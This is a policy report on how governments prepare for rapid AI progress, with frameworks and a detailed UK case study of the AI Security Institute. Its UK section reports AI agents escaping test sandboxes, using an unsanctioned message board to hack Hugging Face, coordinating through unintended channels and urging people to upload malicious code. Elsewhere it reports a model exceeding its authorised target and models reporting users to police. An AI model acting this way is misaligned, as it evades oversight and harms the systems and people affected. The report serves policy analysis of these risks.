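# How Countries Prepare for Rapid AI Progress: Six National Cases and What They Teach

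## What it means for a country to be prepared for rapid AI progress

National preparedness for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's ability to foresee, withstand and respond to the fast changes that AI brings. These changes can come from misuse, such as a wave of automated cyberattacks, from accidents, or from commercial success, when software takes over people's jobs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) lists the main steps governments have taken so far. They have founded AI safety institutes to test advanced models and research their risks, asked or required developers to publish safety plans, and added AI to their risk registers and emergency plans. Some have also required serious incidents to be reported.

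Much of this effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by passing large amounts of data through them and adjusting their weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine a model's output. Training requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can change or withdraw a model after release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter a copy and nobody can recall the model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

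### Readiness, regulation and industrial strategy

Preparedness is easy to confuse with AI readiness, which is how well placed a country is to adopt AI and benefit from it. Most country rankings measure readiness. Preparedness also differs from regulation, which binds the companies that make or use AI, and from industrial strategy, which aims to grow a domestic AI industry.

A small, rich country could have fast networks, a strict AI law, a subsidised national AI company and a civil service that uses AI assistants every day, and still be unprepared if a foreign model that its hospitals rely on started to fail in dangerous ways. Its government might have nobody who could test the model, no official who knew who was in charge, and no legal power over the supplier. A poorer neighbour with little AI in use and no AI statute might cope better if it had a few engineers who could examine the model,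 a general emergency law that covered data centres, and a rehearsed chain of command.

A country can adopt AI rules before it has the capacity to use them. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that the European Union has done this. They say that regulation has weakened Europe's AI industry, and that with few competitive AI firms and a steady loss of talent, Europe lacks the capacity to understand and test the risks it legislates about. Their evidence that regulation caused the decline is thin. Europe's share of notable new models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024, but the EU's AI Act became law only in mid-2024, though they also blame older digital laws. They also count more than 100 experts at the EU's AI Office, which weakens their claim about capacity.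 Mengesha and colleagues argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, that a duty to report serious incidents presupposes an office that can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage.

### Why speed is the difficulty

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, are one measure of how fast AI is improving. The test puts an AI system in small interactive worlds with no stated rules or goal. The system has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes but takes many more actions than people do scores low. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach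 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score came only with a special setup, in which OpenAI's model ran with software adapted for it. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). There was a similar gap in September for the previous model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave it 99.9%, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it 62.7% on the standard setup. Two officials who each saw only one of those numbers would have formed very different ideas of the model. Skill at these puzzles is not in itself dangerous, and a jump on one new test may overstate progress elsewhere. Still, even the lower scores rose from under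 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

Lawmaking is slower than AI progress. Egan and colleagues note that a typical US federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to final implementation, and that the CHIPS Act, a large semiconductor law, spent more than a year in Congress. If an agency had proposed a rule in March 2026 based on the assumption that models could not cope with unfamiliar environments, that assumption would have become false more than a year before the rule took effect.

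Legislatures can act quickly when an emergency is obvious. Congress and the president enacted the CARES Act, the main American relief law at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, little more than a week after negotiations began. But with AI, the harm may be irreversible by the time the emergency is that obvious. If a developer published the weights of a model that could automate catastrophic cyberattacks, a law passed a week later would not undo the release.

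In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect much faster progress. They argue that AI that can speed up research might compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that other researchers are more sceptical that AI will soon surpass people in every field. Countries have reason to prepare whichever view is right, because eight months of AI progress in 2026 were enough to leave an ordinary rule out of date.

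### Three capacities

Egan and colleagues divide preparedness into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

Situational awareness is the ability to detect new AI capabilities and risks, analyse them and judge what they mean for the country. Expert opinion alone is a poor guide. Most virologists in one survey expected no AI model to surpass a top virology team at troubleshooting laboratory problems until after 2030, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was performing on a par with top-tier virologists. Governments therefore need to examine models directly, preferably by testing them before release. Early testing also helps governments anticipate what other models will be able to do, because frontier capabilities tend to appear soon afterwards in cheaper and open-weight models. Developers understand their models best, but the state holds classified knowledge about weapons and infrastructure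 that outsiders lack.

Developers also have a reason to withhold what they learn about their models' behavior. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, under prompts that encouraged initiative, would often try to report serious misconduct by users to police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. A government that depends on voluntary disclosure has to consider that other companies may respond to this example by disclosing less.

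Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when evidence warrants it. Most of the work happens in advance. Officials write playbooks that set out which legal powers they hold, which developments would justify using them, and who must hear of a problem before it grows. Legislators learn early where the law has gaps. These plans become outdated. The American national plan for cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without substantive revision. Egan and colleagues insist that speed must not come at the expense of democratic accountability, but the two are in tension because a power broad enough to cover unforeseen AI risks can also be misused.

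Incident response is the ability to contain serious AI incidents and learn from them. Responders need an agreed definition of an incident, because an attack on an AI system, an attack carried out with AI, and an AI failure that spreads through infrastructure may involve different agencies. They also need to run exercises with AI companies, which will often notice trouble first. After a cyber or biological incident, investigators have to establish what happened, and it may be unclear whether AI played any part. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS analysts describe as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment. The models gained unauthorised access to the internet and then engaged in hacking.

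Each capacity supports the others. Officials learn from testing which rules and rehearsals they need, and from incidents what the testing missed. But the scheme is limited because Egan and colleagues wrote about American national security and largely left out job losses and strained public services.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

A government that accepts all this may still not know what it should be able to do. Officials usually predict risks, rank them by likelihood and impact, and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this method fails for AI, where expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They point to the British risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

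Their alternative, capability-based planning, comes from defence and homeland security. Planners begin with many possible crises and work out which abilities a government would need across them. For example, they might consider an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud machines. Without estimating how likely this is, they can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers would give it access to the cloud provider and let it order a shutdown. The full procedure has five steps.

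1. Planners build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three two-way conditions. For cyberattacks these are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action. Three such conditions yield 2³ = 8 combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each. The rule guards against lopsided choices. Of 15 American national planning scenarios from the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that came out of them.
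2. They list capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing (the action) a deployed AI system (the target). The list runs to 65.
3. They rate each capability in each scenario. Three ratings are yes or no: whether the scenario calls for the capability (A), whether a competent government could improvise it in time (D), and whether the response would fail without it (N). Two more run from 1 to 3, for effectiveness (E) and for harmful side effects (X).
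4. They apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which A holds, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2, so that the capability is relevant, helps at least partly and does no severe harm. An "insurance" rule counts only globally catastrophic or worse scenarios in which the capability helps and has no substitute.
5. They revisit the library and the ratings when warning signs agreed in advance appear.

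The team tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with its own members as raters and at most two ratings for each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, which suggests that a government could start there before deciding how much risk to accept. The order changed when the rule counted only capabilities that alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed system in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so lacking one could defeat the whole response. The gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can handle part of the crisis.

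The paper presents these numbers as tentative, which is right given how few ratings they rest on. A complete exercise would take thousands of expert judgments. The method also covers only what governments need, so it assumes a generally competent state and leaves each country's actual abilities to a separate audit.

### Keeping options open

RAND, an American research organisation, reached related advice in September 2026 with a strategy for the United States that it named Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the reasoning: because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold, the country should spend money now on abilities that keep several strategies available. (Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic.)

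RAND describes seven such strategies. The United States could seek dominance over rivals, develop advanced AI jointly with a group that includes China, or rely on informal coordination, testing and the capacity to recover from incidents. RAND calls this third strategy "Preparedness", a narrower use of the word than usual. The United States could also pursue a verifiable global halt, or stop both its own frontier work and foreign programmes, using force against the latter if necessary. It could accelerate and trust markets to produce safety. If all else failed, it could build hardened settlements so that some people survive. Which strategy makes sense depends on five unknowns.

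| Unknown | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger from AI close? | Buy time, build defences, invest in resilience | The case for faster development strengthens |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress development, or protect civilisation by other means |
| Can people cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
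| Can one actor gain a decisive lead? | A bid for dominance may be sensible | No single actor can dictate terms |
| Can controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some actors can press ahead whatever others do |

RAND recommends investing in four areas instead of planning for only one row: (1) safety research and help for society through disruption; (2) tools for seeing what AI systems and compute exist at home and abroad, and the expertise to regulate them; (3) reform of the security agencies; and (4) the ability of citizens, firms and governments to respond, including emergency plans and public knowledge of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, likewise puts avoiding disaster and preserving long-term options ahead of winning a race.

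Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea to regulation. They argue that because institutions take long to build, a government should acquire staff, information and flexible legal authority before it knows whether it will need strict rules. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost and the burden on companies to be negligible, but their proposals include reporting requirements and mandatory government testing, which would also burden companies. They also hold that almost anything that improves the odds even marginally is worth its cost, which doesn't help a finance ministry choose between two proposals. Capability-based planning is more useful for that choice because it produces a ranking. Some options are also not open to every country. Singapore cannot halt American development, and most governments can in practice choose only among the investments, not the grand strategies.

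### Five questions for six countries

Five questions follow from these frameworks, and a country's answers show how far its preparedness extends beyond published plans.

1. How does the government learn what the strongest models can do? Situational awareness depends on the answer. The relevant evidence is who tests models, when they get access, and whether they can check a developer's own figures. In one of OpenAI's tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model, run without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A government without testers has to take such results on trust.
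2. What can the government require of developers? Policy agility needs legal authority as well as good relations. A voluntary framework, in which developers share a model or a safety plan without a legal duty, can start quickly, but a company can also leave it.
3. What would the government do in an AI emergency? A convincing answer names a lead agency, the powers it would use and the exercises it has held. The escaped-model scenario is a fair test.
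4. How does the government help workers, firms and public services adjust? The CNAS scheme is weakest here, and RAND's work fills some of the gap. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, drew on 26 policy games about severe economic disruption from AI to identify the capabilities and plans that players thought a government would need while social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were all under threat. A separate RAND study of resilience places more weight on how people deploy models than on how companies develop them, and gives firms and local governments a part alongside the state.
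5. What does the country depend on from abroad? Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a growing assumption that deep interdependence is a vulnerability. For AI the dependence may lie in chips, cloud services, models or another government's test results. It also limits emergency action, because a government can cut off compute more easily when the data centre stands on its own soil.

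The six countries in this report face these questions from different positions. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so their governments can regulate those developers under their own laws. The United Kingdom built the first AI safety institute and has the longest record of testing models, most of which come from foreign companies. Canada and France are middle powers, meaning they have real resources and influence but do not host the leading developers. Canada writes its own AI rules, while France works within European Union law. Singapore is a small state that advisers often cite as an example to follow. All six have strong central administrations and money to spend, so their experience may not apply to poorer countries, which could face the same AI models with far fewer officials.

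## United Kingdom: expert testing of AI models without legal powers

The British government has worked hardest on finding out what the strongest AI models can do. Scientists at its AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models, often before release, and advise ministers on the results. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, make a developer correct a fault or delay a launch. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, ministers added money, emergency planning and a diplomatic campaign. Two parliamentary committees told them the country also needed a law.

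### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million to study frontier AI. That November, Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, describes it as the first body of its kind in the world. Its staff were to study what advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, help developers make models more secure before release, and give ministers evidence that did not come from the companies. Other countries later founded their own institutes.

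At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding and was failing within months. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for the early testing that was meant to be central to its work. The MPs wanted the next government to identify the companies that had refused. Labour then won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law.

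In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute but gave it no new powers. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and free speech fell outside its remit.

### What the institute does with a model

Testing starts with an agreement between AISI and a developer. The developer normally gives the testers online access and keeps the weights on its own machines. It may also supply a version with some safeguards switched off, so the testers can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

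The testers then look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They ask the model written questions on subjects such as laboratory work with pathogens. They also run it as an agent, giving it software tools and a goal and letting it work for hours with little help. In a cyber test, the goal might be to break into a practice network. Other staff attack the safeguards by searching for prompts that get the model to give help it should refuse. Some studies compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only the internet, because the model adds little danger if novices could do as well with a search engine.

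Finally, AISI reports its results to ministers, security officials and the developer, which can fix weaknesses before launch. On cyber risks, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence. It publishes some results and keeps others confidential.

A developer can refuse to give AISI early access, which leaves it unable to test the model until customers have it too. A developer can also grant access so late that the testers have only days, or ignore what they report. Open-weight models are a partial exception because AISI can download and examine them without permission, though only after their release.

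The best-known number from the institute's 2026 work comes from hacking tests it published in May. They showed that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete, measured roughly by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows about 5.3-fold a year, so if models could complete one-hour tasks at the start, their successors would manage five-hour tasks a year later and 28-hour tasks after two years. Narayan told Parliament that the most recent models were substantially ahead of even this trend.

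Practice networks are usually easier targets than real ones because nobody is defending them, so the trend does not translate directly into successful attacks. Ministers can still compare it with their own pace. The government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 and was still promising to pass it a year later. By AISI's trend, the longest cyber task a model could reliably finish had grown fivefold over that year.

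AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). That is about as many as the European Union's AI Office, which also has a law to enforce. The October 2026 Budget gave the institute a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money matters because AISI recruits from the same small pool of people as the companies it examines.

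### The summer incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents, including some belonging to AISI, did things their operators had not intended. Narayan's September statement covered incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. In each case, people had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. One agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some agents tried to persuade people to take real-world actions, such as uploading malicious code.

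One of these incidents was OpenAI's July escape, in which the agents used an unsanctioned message board to get round the limits of their test and then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

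Narayan made the statement to Parliament three days later and announced no new duty on developers. The minister said the incidents had all arisen in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some test environments were misconfigured, and some models that had been told they were in a simulation kept treating the real internet as part of it. According to the statement, good existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented every case.

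This account of the causes is fair, but it weakens the case for relying on good practice, because the operators were among the most expert in the world and had not followed it. Narayan also told MPs that the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards. If compliant organisations were still exposed, the best place to stop such an incident is the laboratory where the agent runs. British law sets no specific containment rules for those laboratories.

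AISI's own failure was milder, since its staff had deliberately given the agent internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they run and strengthening the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which agents work. A government that tests dangerous models also has to be able to contain them, which adds to the cost of its testing programme.

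### The measures of 12 October

The government's first broad response came five weeks after the statement. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out three kinds of work.

The most advanced was the government's use of frontier AI in its own cyber defence. Two pilots had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems and detect possible threats, and ministers decided to extend the programme. The count is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain. The programme is still the clearest British case of the state using frontier AI to defend against an AI-driven threat instead of only studying it.

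In the second piece of work, AISI and the NCSC are examining how the state should respond to serious incidents involving autonomous agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it normally handles. Narayan had already told Parliament in September that £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan would fund two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability to respond to agent incidents. The NCSC had also published advice in August on deploying agents securely. Officials are still working out how to respond to an escaped agent, so they evidently had no settled plan when several escaped in the summer.

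Ministers also said they would consider stronger legal protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. One idea was a way to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In aviation and medicine, near misses are valuable evidence because they are far more common than disasters. The government has promised only to look at how such reporting could work and to settle the details with MPs, technical experts and the operators who would have to report.

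In the same announcement, Narayan said developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but current law does not require them to comply.

### The institute's letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published it the next day. The letter (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) was blunter than government scientists' public statements usually are. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

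They were concerned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. They cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work. OpenAI's figure measures the price of the computing, so it shows how heavily the company relies on agents but not how much they discover. Both figures are self-reported by companies with some reason to play up their models' abilities, and AISI cannot inspect their internal work unless they agree.

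Burnham raised the warning on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. The prime minister feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. Woollacott (2026) explains in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this could take people out of the process altogether. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. The prime minister was therefore hearing from both a government institute and the companies whose work had caused the alarm.

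In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair. It also set out four "guardrails" for international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know of them.
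3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt these in an agreement called the Manchester Compact in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

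The first guardrail fits awkwardly with the letter Burnham published the same day. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, a government that signs up to the guardrail either promises something it cannot deliver or accepts that some systems should not be built yet. Burnham has not said which. The second and third guardrails are achievable, but Britain does not yet require them at home. Developers have no general duty to report AI incidents, and independent experts have no right to check developers' work. Other governments may well ask why they should accept obligations that Britain, the host, has not imposed.

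Any compact would also need to include the countries where the leading developers are based. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead through its G20 presidency but needs the United States and China on board. Britain can offer them a respected testing body but has little leverage over either.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had suffered a cyberattack the week before. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to meet tougher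 standards and report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and outside IT providers. As drafted, it leaves out government services, including the Department for Work and Pensions, but the government has promised an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether to include them.

Burnham's office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Treasury's list of AI security items comes to £415 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure, and £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" of defensive AI agents. The two descriptions overlap but don't match, and the biosecurity money may overlap with the defence programme that Narayan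 announced in September, so adding up the figures in the press releases would probably count some money twice.

At the start of December 2026 the measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AISI's testing of frontier models | Operating, where developers agree |
| NCSC advice on deploying agents securely | Published in August; not binding |
| Frontier AI in government cyber defence | Two pilots have reported results; wider use announced |
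| Response plan for incidents involving agents | In preparation |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Announced on 30 November |
| Extra £500 million | Allocated in the October Budget |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| AISI's proposals for international standards | Due before the Miami G20 meeting |
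| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 |

### Ten gaps

MPs had already examined what was missing. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

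The result, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November. It calls AISI's work invaluable but not enough, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps. The right-hand column below shows the closest measure the UK has or plans for each.

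| Gap | Why it matters | Nearest existing or planned measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Nobody can say when a model is too dangerous to release | Work on technical standards at AISI |
| 2. No legal power to see models | A developer can refuse a test | Voluntary agreements |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | A company's own figures may be the only ones | Promised support for firms that check AI systems |
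| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Harm can start before release, as it did in the summer | NCSC advice |
| 5. No duty to produce safety evidence before release | The burden of proof falls on outsiders | AISI tests, where developers agree |
| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | Ministers may learn of a failure late or never | Near-miss reporting, under consideration |
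| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Officials can only ask a company to stop | Public appeals to developers |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model | Tests after publication |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Injured people may struggle to establish who is responsible | General civil and consumer law |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Insiders often see danger first | General employment law |

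The gaps depend on one another. A power to halt deployment, the seventh gap, would be hard to use without an agreed threshold of unacceptable risk, and officials could not show that a model had crossed that threshold without access to it. Incident reporting could come first, because it needs the least agreement about how much risk is tolerable and would supply evidence for closing the other gaps.

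The committee doubts that one statute would be enough and suggests that five approaches may have to work together: targeted laws against known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

It also calls for a regulator separate from AISI. The split makes sense because developers are likely to speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them, and scientists can report a worrying result without having to decide what to do about it. Similarly, in British aviation one body investigates accidents and another enforces the rules. The main difficulty is staffing. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the companies for the same few experts, or rely on AISI's evidence. If it relied on AISI's evidence, its legal right to see models would have to extend to AISI's testers.

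Another parliamentary committee had reached a similar view. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) looked at discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy when an AI system harms them. The committee called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, Woollacott reported in September in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The two inquiries started from different harms, so their agreement is some evidence that a regulator is needed.

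By convention, the government replies to a select committee report within two months, so its formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027. Burnham's announcements, made twelve days after the report, take up incident reporting and independent checks as aims for an international agreement rather than for British law.

### The case for relying on expertise

Ministers have given two main reasons for the present arrangement. One is that the law should regulate AI where people use it. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the Lords a similar answer in October 2025 and listed laws that already apply, including data protection, competition and equality law (Lloyd,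 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, the medicines regulator handles a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator handles a bank's lending model, because each has knowledge of its sector that a general AI regulator would lack.

The argument for regulating AI where people use it is strong for ordinary products but much weaker for frontier models, as events in 2026 showed. In April, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that nearly all AI systems should be regulated where people use them, while AISI built up the evidence on risks. A few months later, agents escaped from test environments before their models had been deployed, so a hospital or bank regulator would have had no reason to examine them.

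The other argument is that a capable state matters more than a long statute. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a minister named public-sector capability, especially at AISI, as the first building block of public trust. In an October speech, Narayan gave a historical example. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

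The example supports the committee's case at least as well as the minister's. AISI has many more experts than the few inspectors of 1833, but it lacks the right of entry that Parliament gave them to inspect mills. Narayan's argument does hold on the order of events, since Britain could test models in 2023 only because it had not waited for a law. The institute can also change a test in days when models improve, while Parliament might need years to amend a technical definition.

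Any British statute would also have limited reach because, as the committee notes, most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it could not easily inspect a training run in California, and a company that disliked the conditions could launch elsewhere first. If the rules were heavy-handed, AISI might even lose some of the early access that companies now grant voluntarily. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, other developers employ staff there, and few companies would give up a large, rich market to avoid tests they already undergo voluntarily. A narrow law that made current practice compulsory would therefore be less risky than a broad one.

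During 2026 ministers stopped ruling out a frontier AI law, but they have not published one. Westminster Brief records that in May a minister answered criticism of voluntary commitments by pointing to rules at the point of use and to new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

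MPs also have to press for information. In September, Byrne wrote to ask for a meeting with AISI as soon as possible, after a request had gone unconfirmed for nearly two months. AISI gave evidence in October, but it has no founding statute and so no statutory duties to Parliament.

### Foresight, jobs and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

British officials had imagined some of these problems early. For the Bletchley summit, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In the first scenario, powerful and unpredictable open models cause serious harm. In the second, capable but narrow systems displace many workers. The third has a crowded market of moderately capable tools and widespread misuse. In the fourth,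 a system becomes so general that nobody can test all its uses, and in the fifth, AI disappoints its investors.

The scenarios carry no probabilities, so departments can test a policy against all five without first agreeing on a forecast. This resembles the first step in the capability-based planning that Mengesha and colleagues recommend. The next step is to list what the state would need to be able to do in each scenario, and Britain was slow to do this. Three years passed between the first scenarios and the announcement that officials were planning for serious incidents involving AI agents.

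The government has done even less to prepare for changes in work. In January 2026 it set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to study the effects on jobs, and raised its target for AI training to 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. The training mainly teaches people to use AI tools, which may help them keep up in their current jobs, but it is not designed to support people whose occupations disappear. The October Budget added £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry and how the country should prepare, but this money does not cover wages or retraining. By comparison, the new money for AISI totals £120 million.

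Ministers have promised more than any programme yet provides. Narayan said in October that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". If AI reduced office employment sharply within a year or two, the government would have better information than before but would still have to improvise most of its response.

The UK's other measure of progress is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government and ministers adopted in January 2025. Most of its 50 commitments concern compute, data, skills, and the use of AI in business and public services. A year later the government said that it had met 38 of them. It made this assessment itself, and it can count a commitment as met once a programme has started, even if the programme has achieved nothing. Meeting all 50 would mostly show that the country was ready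 to adopt AI, not that officials could handle an escaped AI agent or a sudden loss of jobs.

One of the plan's aims is to build more AI capacity in Britain, which could reduce its dependence on other countries. The 2026 Budget added £60 million to a Sovereign AI Fund that invests in British AI companies, along with money for chip design in Edinburgh. Narayan's reason was that the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". These sums are small compared with what the leading developers spend, and the same Budget also deepened that reliance. A new £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab gets tools it could not build itself, but the government also receives a large benefit from two companies whose models AISI has to judge.

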